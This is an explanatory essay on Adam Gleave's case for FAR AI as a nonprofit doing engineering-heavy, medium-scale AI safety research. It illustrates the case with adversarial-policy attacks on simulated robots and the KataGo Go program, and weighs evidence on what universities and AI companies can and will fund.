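# Nonprofit labs for AI safety research that needs more engineering than universities support: Adam Gleave's case for FAR AI

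## What gap was FAR AI founded to fill?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, through accident or because a system pursues goals its makers never intended. Most of it happens in university groups, frontier AI companies and nonprofits. In a university group, a professor supervises doctoral students, who write most of their own software and have a good deal of freedom to choose their topics. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. They have their own safety teams and plenty of compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR are funded by grants and donations, and often concentrate on one problem. A few researchers work alone, on personal grants.

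FAR AI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It began in 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research and now writes its name FAR.AI. Its co-founder and chief executive, Adam Gleave, finished a doctorate in artificial intelligence at UC Berkeley that year under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He had earlier worked at Google DeepMind with the safety researchers Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving. Gleave argues that the organisation is needed because some promising safety research takes more engineering than a university group can supply, and AI companies have other priorities. He and his colleagues developed this argument over about two years, adding the point about companies late in that period.

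### Researchers without a team

In October 2021, before FAR AI's public launch, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, granted $425,800 for salaries and equipment to a set of projects on misalignment in language models, where text-generating models behave in ways people don't want. Ethan Perez, who led the projects, planned to hire and supervise four engineers. A second grant from Open Philanthropy added $463,693 over 18 months.

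The Fund for Alignment Research announced itself on 6 July 2022 with a post that was mostly a recruitment notice. It said that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but lacked "the institutional framework and hiring pipeline" to get them, and that many talented people wanted to work on AI safety but had no way to get started in the field. The fund planned to hire these people to work for the researchers.

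Four researchers led it. Perez had just finished a doctorate at New York University, Gleave and Scott Emmons were still doctoral candidates at Berkeley, and Claudia Shi was one at Columbia. The fund first supported their own projects, so the founders had firsthand experience of the shortage they described. They were trying the same arrangement with two professors' research groups, David Krueger's at Cambridge and Jacob Steinhardt's at Berkeley.

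The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) already served similar clients. The founders of the Fund for Alignment Research described BERI's offer as "operations as a service" and their own as "a technical team as a service". BERI mainly hired people its partners had asked for, whereas the fund would recruit, train and manage engineers itself, then assign them to partners' projects. The fund would also work mostly with individual researchers, while BERI worked with whole labs. If demand exceeded supply, the fund would choose the projects it thought most promising, so from the start its role included judging research as well as supplying labour.

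The fund offered research engineers, who build and run the software and experiments that a project depends on, contracts of 6 to 12 months at $50 to $100 an hour, with possible renewal. The post's annual pay figures for an operations manager imply a working year of 2,000 hours, which puts a full-time engineer at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Researchers who received the help paid nothing, though the fund planned to charge heavy users at cost later. According to the job advertisement for the *Operations Manager*, the fund had six full-time equivalent staff, all of them contractors because it operated under another charity's legal umbrella and so could not employ people directly.

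The first engineers were to build a reliable set of implementations of algorithms that learn from human feedback, train language models on written comments about their output, and search for weaknesses in narrowly superhuman systems such as KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

The argument that companies lack a commercial incentive to do this work came later and does not appear in the launch post. The original rationale hardly mentions companies, and where they do appear, it is as employers of researchers the fund might help. The advertisement for an operations manager mentions trial collaborations with individual researchers in industry as well as academia. In July 2022 the fund was for anyone who had a good project but too few people to carry it out.

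### The long tail

Later in 2022 Gleave gave a broader diagnosis, based on how the whole field divided its effort. He saw a few research agendas (lines of research, each with its own problem, method and planned sequence of projects) being pursued at scale. Two of them took up most of the field's effort: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside a model. He also saw a long tail of very different agendas, each pursued by one to three people, mostly graduate students or independent researchers.

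Gleave believed that many ideas in the tail could grow, but stayed small because they lacked institutional support. He did not blame the big organisations, which had good reason to concentrate on their own agendas, but their combined decisions left valuable work neglected.

This is a larger claim than the one in the launch post. Almost anyone can agree that a researcher who lacks staff has a practical problem. The claim that the field as a whole neglects good ideas also depends on the ideas being good, and a long tail of agendas doesn't prove that they are. Some agendas have one person working on them because nobody else finds them convincing. Gleave could point to healthy demand from researchers for the fund's help, which is some evidence that they were short of engineers but weak evidence that their projects deserved them, since the engineers were free.

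### How companies entered the argument

By the autumn of 2023, the rationale covered companies as well as universities. The notes to *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave (CEO, FAR AI)*, an October 2023 episode of engineer Soroush Pour's podcast, the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show, describe FAR AI's field as research "too resource-intensive for academia but not ready for commercialisation". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has a nearly identical line in its directory entry, *FAR AI*. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), the organisation's end-of-year report, gives a stronger version, in which FAR AI selects agendas that are too big for a lone researcher, inside or outside a university, and "not aligned with the interests of for-profit organizations".

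These two wordings have different implications. A company will want an idea that is not ready for commercialisation once somebody has shown that it works, but it may ignore an idea that does not fit its interests, however well it works. FAR AI's portfolio at the end of 2023 fits poorly with the second, stronger wording. It included training models from language feedback, which the founders had presented in 2022 as a way to use less data than reinforcement learning from human feedback needs. A company that trains chatbots has good reason to want that, and Gleave himself had counted human feedback among the few agendas that large organisations already backed.

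Gleave gave his fullest account of the gap in a March 2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Exploitable by Default*. He criticized companies for taking a narrow approach. Their safety teams concentrate on making present models safe, which he thought reasonable, but he doubted that anyone could yet tell whether those methods would give strong guarantees for much more advanced systems. He said universities explore far more widely, but academics can rarely get beyond "a really toy prototype", a demonstration far smaller than the scale at which the idea would be used.

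He called the research between the two "medium-scale". It needs a few engineers for about a year, and modest compute, to build a prototype and "derisk" an agenda, which means finding out whether its main idea holds up before anyone spends a lot of money on it.

At the pay rates in the launch post, three engineers for a year would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 before any compute, and both of the early Open Philanthropy grants fall in that range. A doctoral student can't afford that, but it is a very small sum for a frontier AI company. So if companies leave medium-scale work undone, the reason must be what they choose to focus on rather than the price.

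Gleave still thought a doctorate was usually the best training for a "research lead", someone who can come up with an agenda and judge it. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argued this in the same month in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, an essay that mainly sets out Gleave's opinions. A doctoral student can count on three to five years of funding, long enough to try two or more risky agendas, and with a hands-off supervisor can work on almost anything. People often learn engineering faster and better in a company, but companies often set their agendas from the top down, and existing safety nonprofits, including Redwood, Apollo, METR and ARC, often have theirs fixed in advance.

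On this account, the people who are free to choose a problem have no engineers, while the engineers work at organisations with set agendas. A nonprofit can therefore fill the gap only if it stays open to agendas it did not start with, which is hard. Gleave has conceded that FAR AI can't support everything and that it favours empirical, engineering-heavy work, so a researcher with a mostly theoretical agenda would be no better off.

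### From prototype to scale

The remedy that Gleave had in mind works as a sequence:

1. FAR AI picks an agenda from the long tail. In the original version the idea belonged to an outside researcher who went on leading the work.
2. It supplies what that researcher lacks, chiefly engineers, along with junior researchers and people who can write up results.
3. The team spends something like a year on a prototype, large enough to show whether the idea survives beyond a toy setting.
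4. If the results disappoint, FAR AI drops the agenda and the engineers move to another. If they are good, it invests more.
5. A successful agenda then grows, either inside FAR AI or at an AI company that takes it up. Gleave expected that companies would adopt an idea once all it needed was concrete work at scale.

Most agendas in the tail will presumably fail, and nobody knows beforehand which ones, so it makes sense to test several with few resources for each. *What's New at FAR.AI* contrasts other AI safety labs, which bet on a single research direction, with FAR AI, which pursues "a diverse portfolio of projects". A standing team suits this approach better than hiring for one grant at a time, because an engineer whose project has failed can move to the next one.

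FAR AI started as a service for other people's projects, but within a few years it had largely become a lab. In 2022 Gleave raised the possibility of bringing research leads in-house, and by December 2023 FAR AI did most of its research itself, alongside outside collaborations.

The other change concerns the fifth step, where the reasoning was weakest. The more strongly someone believes that an agenda runs against commercial interests, the less reason they have to expect a company to pick it up. The December 2023 wording has this problem, which the milder wording, that companies are narrow and the idea is not ready yet, avoids. By September 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, Gleave was saying that a nonprofit often develops something and then finds nobody to hand it to. The organisation's current home page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*,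 gives its goal as closing the "research-adoption gap".

### Three claims to test

Without its changes of wording, the rationale rests on three claims about institutions, and each could turn out to be false on its own.

**Universities cannot do this work.** This claim is about projects that need a few engineers for a year and modest compute, so evidence about much larger projects doesn't settle it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Gleave says that academic computer science "is not structured to support" the training of frontier models. He is very probably right, but such training takes more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and medium-scale research takes a tiny fraction of that. If university groups regularly carried out medium-scale projects, that would be evidence against his claim.

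**Companies will not do this research.** In the weak form of this claim, they will not do it until someone else has built a prototype. In the strong form, they will not do it at all, because it does not help their business. If company safety teams took up exploratory agendas unprompted, with no immediate use for their current models, that would undermine both forms. If a company adopted an agenda after someone outside had built a prototype, that would refute only the strong form, and it is what Gleave's plan called for.

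**A nonprofit can fill the gap.** This claim does not follow from the other two, since there may be a gap that no institution can fill. A nonprofit has to attract engineers whom companies also want, pay for compute out of donations, and keep dropping weak agendas even after its staff have grown attached to them. Evidence for the claim would be a record of agendas that began as one person's idea, went through a prototype, and then grew, at FAR AI or elsewhere, to a size their originators could not have reached alone.

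## How did one research programme outgrow a university project?

Gleave's research on adversarial policies shows how a project can become too large for one doctoral student to run. An adversarial policy is a game-playing agent trained only to make one particular opponent, called the victim, fail. Gleave began this work at Berkeley with experiments that could run on a desktop computer. Three years later, he and a larger team used the same idea against a Go program stronger than any human. Training their best attacker would have taken one data-centre graphics chip about six years.

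Both projects are about robustness, which is how well a system keeps working on unusual inputs or against an opponent trying to make it fail. Researchers already knew that adding a little noise to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it, and some had similarly attacked game-playing agents by tampering with what the agent sees. Gleave found this unrealistic, since anyone who can rewrite a robot's sensor readings has easier ways to break it. He wanted an attacker that could affect the victim only by acting in their shared environment, as another driver does on a road.

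### The robot games

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used four two-player games between simulated robots: a penalty shoot-out, a game in which a runner must get past a blocker to a finish line, and two versions of sumo wrestling, one with humanoids and one with four-legged "ants". They didn't have to train the victims, because a team at OpenAI had already trained and released them. That team had used self-play, where a system learns by playing copies or earlier versions of itself. Each victim had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps (a time step is one moment at which the robot observes and acts).

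The attack was simple. The team froze the victim so that it could no longer learn, then trained a new opponent against it from scratch, rewarding wins and penalising losses and draws. The opponent trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's total.

In the finish-line game, the adversary played the blocker. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, but the runner still failed. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. In the shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper also fell over and wriggled on the ground without trying to stop the ball, and the kicker often failed to kick it.

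To check whether any strange behaviour would have confused the victims, the team tried opponents that moved at random or didn't move at all. These won less than 1% of games at sumo and in the finish-line game, so strangeness alone was not enough there. They won 30% to 50% of shoot-outs, probably because a goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score. The famous falling goalkeeper is therefore weaker evidence than the falling blocker.

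The team also "blindfolded" the runner by replacing its information about the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The blindfolded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, but it did worse against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. So the runner had lost to the adversary because of what it saw, not because the adversary was physically in its way.

The attack did not work everywhere. A humanoid sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so in that game the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less often than normal opponents did. It also did badly against the ants. Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when the team repeated the attack, they got a new adversary that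 won at least as often, this time by tripping the runner up.

All six authors were at Berkeley, and the work needed little equipment. Training one adversary took about 8 hours on four processor cores. In December 2020, in the first episode of AXRP, a podcast hosted by the researcher Daniel Filan, Gleave said that these were experiments "you can run on a desktop PC in under 24 hours". That is true of a single run, but the team trained five adversaries for each of eleven victims. All of those runs would take one four-core machine about 18 days, not counting any tuning, which is still manageable for a doctoral student.

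Gleave also told AXRP that nobody knew whether the attack would work on a state-of-the-art system such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He suspected that it would work on the neural network alone, but he expected the full system to be much harder to beat because it also plays out possible continuations before it moves. The attack would have to work even after this search had shown the consequences of a bad move.

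### Attacking a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues took up that question with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. With no search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional. The team estimated that it becomes superhuman somewhere above 128 visits.

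The team could not simply plug KataGo into the robot-game software, so they modified KataGo's own training code. The adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. They also had to rewrite the search. A normal Go program searches as if its opponent would play the same way, which is a poor assumption against a very different program. The new search therefore used KataGo's network for KataGo's turns.

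An untrained program that played only against the strongest KataGo would lose every game and learn very little, so the team built a curriculum of progressively harder opponents. The longer version had 28 stages, beginning with an early, weak KataGo network and ending with the strongest one using 131,072 search visits per move.

The first successful attack needed little computing power, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 graphics chip running for 20.4 days. The team used a newer chip, on which the work amounted to 12 days, so a single workstation could have done it in under two weeks. The adversary took one corner of the board, left a few stray stones in KataGo's much larger area, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules in use, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders that player's stones alone, so the stray stones eliminated most of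 KataGo's score. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, since human players would have agreed that KataGo had won. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the weakness was also easy to fix. The team wrote a rule into KataGo that stopped it from passing too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

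They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and for a while the attempt seemed likely to fail. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a team member recalled that the team had considered cancelling the run and kept it going only because some chips in their cluster were idle. A few days later, the adversary's win rate jumped.

It had found what the team called the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network misjudges such rings and typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the whole ring. A human amateur would see the danger and capture the small group inside first.

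The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when it searched 4,096 visits per move. The adversary also won 97.3% of games against the original program at 4,096 visits, so its success didn't depend on the patch. Even at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it won 72% of 50 games. Search made KataGo harder to beat, as Gleave had predicted in 2020, but didn't make it safe from the adversary.

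This adversary needed 2,223 V100 GPU-days, 109 times as much as the passing attack. The team estimated that this was 14% of the computing that went into KataGo, and a later recalculation lowered the figure to 10%. They could have stopped sooner, since a version with about half the training already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits. But a group with only a workstation would probably have stopped at the passing attack, the result Go players found easiest to dismiss. This is the episode's best support for Gleave's complaint that academic projects rarely get past a toy prototype.

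Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server more than 90% of the time without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap normally meant for beginners. The adversary itself plays badly and loses to human amateurs. But it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

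### The two projects side by side

| | Robot games | KataGo attack |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | About 32 processor-core hours per adversary | 2,223 V100 GPU-days for the main adversary |
| People | Six authors, all at Berkeley | Eleven authors, from FAR AI, Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere |
| Time | About 8 hours per adversary; first version 2019, conference paper 2020 | About six years if run on one V100; first version November 2022, conference paper July 2023 |
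| Software | Ready-made victims, simulator and learning library | KataGo's training code, plus a new search method, a curriculum and a patched victim |

The basic method stayed the same, and the difference comes mainly from the victim, KataGo. Its search makes every training game use a lot of compute, and the adversary had to play against increasing amounts of search. The main adversary therefore used 14% of KataGo's training compute but played less than 2% as many games.

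The extra labour that the Go project took is harder to estimate, because Wang and colleagues list what each person did but not for how long. The work also continued after the first version came out. Wang and colleagues reported a win rate of just over 77% against KataGo with superhuman search in an abstract that FAR AI posted in January 2023, and over 97% in the final paper.

### Could anyone fix it?

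In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against an updated network searching just 32 visits. The research team then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the network searching 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence over a longer period, along with two other defences. By May 2024 KataGo had been training on cyclic positions for well over a year, but a new adversary still won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to cyclic positions. It got a December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

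The team also spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary, then training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat every earlier adversary, but the ninth still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A fresh adversary, trained with 5% of KataGo's compute, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training made some attacks harder.

The remaining possible cause was KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might misjudge large rings. The team trained a new Go program using a vision transformer, a design without that local bias. It reached the level of top human players, but an adversary beat it 78% of the time. Tseng and colleagues also cite ResTNet, a 2024 program by another team that combines both designs. It resisted cyclic positions better than a conventional network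 but was still vulnerable to them.

These tests took nearly five times as much computing as the original attack. The figures that Tseng and colleagues list for their new adversaries and the transformer program add up to roughly 10,600 V100 GPU-days. Yet the paper has only five authors, and one of them, Tom Tseng of FAR AI, wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments. That staffing looks rather like a doctoral project's. Tseng had also worked on the first Go paper and could build on its code, which is an advantage of keeping a team together between projects.

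### Who did the work

FAR AI and Berkeley appear to have shared the early Go work, rather than the nonprofit taking over after the university ran out of capacity. Of the eleven people on the first Go paper, five gave FAR AI as an affiliation and five gave Berkeley, with Gleave giving both. Gleave started at FAR AI in January 2022, while still a doctoral student, so he was changing institutions as the project was getting under way. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where he had done his doctoral research, also announced the result on its website. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) opens with the same text as FAR AI's announcement.

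University researchers also supplied some of the most important ideas. Michael Dennis at Berkeley prompted the project by building a board position that confused KataGo. Tony Wang at MIT invented the new search method and ran many of the experiments. FAR AI's staff wrote the patch for KataGo, trained adversaries against the patched version, tested the attack on other Go programs and built the website, while Gleave managed the project. The staff's role was much like that of the technical team the Fund for Alignment Research had offered in 2022. The project shows that such a team can be useful to academics, but not that Berkeley or MIT would have failed without one, since neither tried.

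The idea did not depend on a nonprofit either. A team at Google DeepMind developed a similar attack at around the same time and used it on a private copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. That version of AlphaZero was weaker than KataGo at its strongest and may not have been superhuman, but a frontier AI company evidently thought the question was worth some of its researchers' time.

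The Go work is also a single case, and one that Gleave chose. He had led the robot project, believed the method might carry over to stronger systems, and made KataGo one of FAR AI's first targets. The project fits his description of medium-scale research, work for a few engineers over about a year, but that is to be expected of an example from his own career. Estimating how often universities have to abandon such work would require looking at projects he didn't choose, including ones that academic groups finished without outside engineers.

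## Why would universities and AI companies leave such work undone?

Abandoned projects rarely leave a public record, so the evidence on whether universities can do medium-scale research is mostly indirect. It concerns what universities reward, whom they employ and how much compute their researchers can use.

### What earns credit in a university

Doctoral students in machine learning build their careers on papers, especially first-author papers, and the first author is usually whoever did most of the work. Engineering for a shared project brings much less credit. The first Go paper had eleven authors, and a student who spent a year making the software for such a project reliable could easily end up in the middle of the list. A student's funding also supports one person and rarely includes money to hire engineers.

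Professors can hire, but they usually need grants to do it. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, although its total funding held steady. The share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. More of the money is going to fewer, larger efforts. They also argue that when promotion depends on grants, professors will study what they can get funded rather than what they think matters most. This argument rests largely on their own experience, and they suggest surveys to test it.

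Gleave also complained to AXRP in 2020 that machine learning researchers liked "flashy results" too much. His robot paper had benefited because people loved the videos, but other papers that he thought were just as important technically got far less attention because they were harder to turn into a good video or tweet. This complaint applies to the whole field, though, and FAR AI has to win attention there too. Its demonstration that an amateur could beat a superhuman Go program is among the flashiest results in AI safety research.

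In March 2022, a few months before the Fund for Alignment Research launched, PabloAMC (2022) wrote in a forum post, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, that safety should become a respected academic field, partly because writing papers forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. In the comments, Jaime Sevilla suggested that the safety community define the problems and academics solve them. Sevilla based this on ImageNet, an image-labelling contest that a University of Toronto team won in 2012 with a neural network called AlexNet.

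Steven Byrnes doubted that academics were better even at well-defined problems. Byrnes argued that interpretability had been well defined for at least two years, yet much of the progress had come from Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. Byrnes added that companies and governments, not academic groups, build rockets and ultra-precise telescope mirrors. Sevilla replied that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's predictions. Another commenter, Simon Skade, said that the need to publish pushes academics towards current systems and quick subproblems. PabloAMC thought this was exaggerated, and that some such distortion was better than having a field that could hardly measure its progress.

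Byrnes's example of telescope mirrors is a bad one, because the University of Arizona has a laboratory that casts and polishes some of the largest in the world. Caltech and MIT also run LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves. So universities can organise long, shared engineering work, but these projects have large dedicated budgets and permanent technical staff. A project that needs three engineers for a year is too small to justify an organisation like LIGO and too big for a student. The size of a problem may therefore matter more than how well it is defined. SHAP and LIME, for instance, were ideas that a few people could develop.

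### Staff, pay and compute

Few computing departments employ the kind of staff that medium-scale research needs. The Computing Research Association's (CRA's) 2025 salary survey covered 134 North American departments. According to CRA's *Faculty Salaries*, only 39 of them reported pay for staff researchers, 233 people in all, compared with 4,807 tenured and tenure-track professors. Not all of those researchers will be engineers.

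Their median pay was $126,250 for nine months, or about $168,000 for a full year, which is within the range that the Fund for Alignment Research offered engineers in 2022. A university that created such posts could therefore have competed with the fund for staff. Postdoctoral researchers, who are much more common in research groups than their 376 entries in the survey suggest, earned a median of only $66,504 for nine months.

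Neither a university nor a nonprofit can easily match the companies' pay. According to Transformer, the average computer science doctoral stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* tracked 42,000 AI researchers in US employment records. Between 2001 and 2019, the share working in industry rose from 48% to 68%, and young researchers drove the growing movement out of universities. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* that publishing at AI conferences predicts a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to academia. A university group that trains good research engineers can expect to lose many of them.

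Compute also limits what universities can do. Gleave says they can't support frontier training, but medium-scale research needs far less compute. An April 2024 survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) is a better guide to whether universities can support that research. Its 50 respondents, mostly doctoral students, were academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four graphics chips for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. Some waited two or three days for a turn on their university's machines.

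Only one of the two attacks on KataGo falls within that limit. On four chips of the type the team used, the passing attack would take about three days, and the main adversary, which found the cyclic attack, would take about eleven months. A typical academic group could therefore have produced the passing attack, which Go players dismissed, but probably not the cyclic attack that convinced them.

That limit varies a lot, and more money can raise it. The survey was small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited people through social media and word of mouth. One respondent expected Swiss universities to share a cluster that turned out to have 10,000 high-end chips. Allen and Taufer report that a pilot of a national AI research resource in the United States supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In 2024, a machine with eight A100 chips, then a standard choice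 for AI research, cost less than $200,000. That is less than half of the Open Philanthropy grant that paid for Perez's engineers, so a funder could have given a university group the equipment instead.

More computing power doesn't guarantee better research, either. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 papers from leading conferences on language processing. Papers that reported more computing power tended to get more citations, but computing power explained little of the difference in citations. This only partly answers Gleave, because a sample of published papers leaves out projects that researchers dropped for lack of computing power.

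Lack of interest is no longer a good explanation. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on robustness, defences, limiting what models can do and modelling threats rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Some of the yearly counts are below 50 papers, which makes those shares unstable, but a change this large is hard to dismiss. The area Gleave chose for his own research has therefore become crowded. Agent foundations, a theoretical field that tries to define ideas such as agency precisely, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but it needs hardly any engineers.

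So universities can do medium-scale research, but a group needs unusual funding to do it, and the people who do the engineering get little credit.

### What companies were publishing

Frontier AI companies have the engineers and the compute. In March 2024 Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that Meta had just announced $70 billion of investment in compute, and that 1% of it would come close to doubling the world's spending on AI safety. Companies might still leave safety research undone because it brings no profit, because it doesn't help with the models they are building now, or because they won't let their staff publish the results. A nonprofit's prototype may persuade them to take up research that is merely too early to help with current models, but not research that brings no profit. If publication is the obstacle, a company may already have done the work in private.

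The most detailed evidence comes from Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They did this by reading the companies' websites and running a keyword search of a large collection of preprints for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They put each paper in a single category and judged what a company could gain from each kind of research through its reputation, compliance with regulation, or more useful products.

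| Area of research | Papers | What a company could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | More helpful chatbots, often quickly |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect help with model design, and an attraction for recruits |
| Robustness | 10 | Access to high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Compliance with regulation |
| Power-seeking (AI systems that gather resources or influence) | 3 | Little until systems become more capable |
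| Honest AI | 3 | More reliable products |
| Safety by design (AI built so that its safety is easier to prove) | 2 | Little in the near term |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Help with privacy law and safety arguments |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave so that people can study them) | 1 | Little, with a risk of bad publicity and legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Better products, but unclear blame when things go wrong |
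| Control (keeping a model safe even if it has harmful aims) | 0 | Little beyond being able to use riskier models |

The counts are rough. Arthur Conmy, commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, wrote that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues also left out results that companies shared in other forms, and they acknowledge that some relevant DeepMind work on multi-agent systems fell outside their search. Gleave was among the people who gave them feedback.

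The figures are also more than two years old. Transformer has since reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its interpretability work. The zero for control is an especially poor guide to 2026, because Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up such work if outsiders showed it was promising.

### Profit, timing and publication

The claim that companies have no incentive doesn't fit robustness well. In 2020 Gleave himself told AXRP that he expected strong commercial demand for techniques that test whether a system can be trusted, including adversarial policies and interpretability. He said that regulators would probably cover safety-critical uses, and that a system that misbehaved would bring terrible publicity. Delaney and colleagues similarly called robustness "key to further commercializing AI systems". They thought it might be even less neglected than their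 count suggested, since companies have reason to hide results that could help attackers.

Still, a company that wants robust products may not pay for as much robustness as Gleave thinks advanced AI will need. In 2024 he told The Cognitive Revolution that as models grew, their robustness was improving much more slowly than their capabilities. Defences also take compute and development time, and can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. A company can sensibly stop once its customers are satisfied, even though a determined attacker may still be able to get past the defences.

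The "no incentive" claim is stronger for model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, the three areas where Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers and did not expect companies' incentives to improve much. Research on model organisms could even hurt a company, because a court may be more likely to find it negligent if it knew how its products could go wrong. An outside lab doesn't face that risk. But government is another alternative to companies. The British government's research agency ARIA has put £59 million into one form of safety by design, far more than a medium-scale project costs.

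A method's readiness explains more of the pattern. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour nearly ready methods, such as improvements to reinforcement learning from human feedback, over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Their forecast about control follows the same logic and closely matches Gleave's plan for successful prototypes.

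Interpretability is the best counterexample. It offered companies only indirect benefits, but they published 19 papers on it, mostly from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives. A company whose leaders believe in an exploratory agenda can evidently support it for years, but that support may not be secure. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that the company had room then for research without a commercial use, but that staying insulated from commercial pressure would probably be harder now.

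The evidence on publication review is thinner. One anonymous former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff who checked papers for anything unflattering. The former employee said that most of their comments were about appearances rather than quality, and that the reviews influenced which projects people were willing to start, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company may block. The economists in the Becker Friedman Institute summary found that AI researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry then wrote 65% fewer papers a year. But this figure covers all AI research, and the same people filed far more patents, so the change of job explains at least some of the drop.

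If review only keeps finished work private, a nonprofit may repeat work that a company has already done. The public still gains, because other researchers can check and use the nonprofit's version. But a lab like FAR AI can't tell from a lack of papers whether companies have ignored a subject or kept their work private, which makes it hard to know which agendas are neglected.

### Do AI agents replace the engineers?

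When Gleave made his case, a project's software needed human engineers, but AI agents can now do much of that work. Delaney and colleagues had already expected AI to assist much more safety research over time. If a doctoral student can direct a team of agents, "a few engineers for a year" is no longer the limit of what a university group can attempt.

AI agents are easiest to trust with tasks whose results a program can check, such as code that must pass tests. Safety experiments can rarely be checked this way. When KataGo lost to the passing attack, no program could have determined whether the team had found a real weakness or a quirk of the scoring rules. People had to argue about it and then design a better experiment. Agents could have written the patch for KataGo and much of the training code, but a person would still have had to decide that the patch was worth making.

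Agents also don't remove the need for compute. The later Go experiments were already limited more by compute than by staffing. Better software might have shortened the training runs, but a student with four chips would still have needed years to finish them. Running dozens of agents also costs money, and most of the academics in the 2024 survey had no budget for renting computers.

Companies may gain the most from agents because they often have stronger models in-house than anyone outside can use, as Delaney and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Among outsiders, the lone researchers in Gleave's long tail probably have the most to gain, since they could now build their own prototypes. They would then have less need for a nonprofit that mainly lends out engineers, but would still benefit from one that provides compute and experienced judgement about which results to believe. This is an inference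 from what the Go projects needed, and the balance could differ for research that uses less compute.

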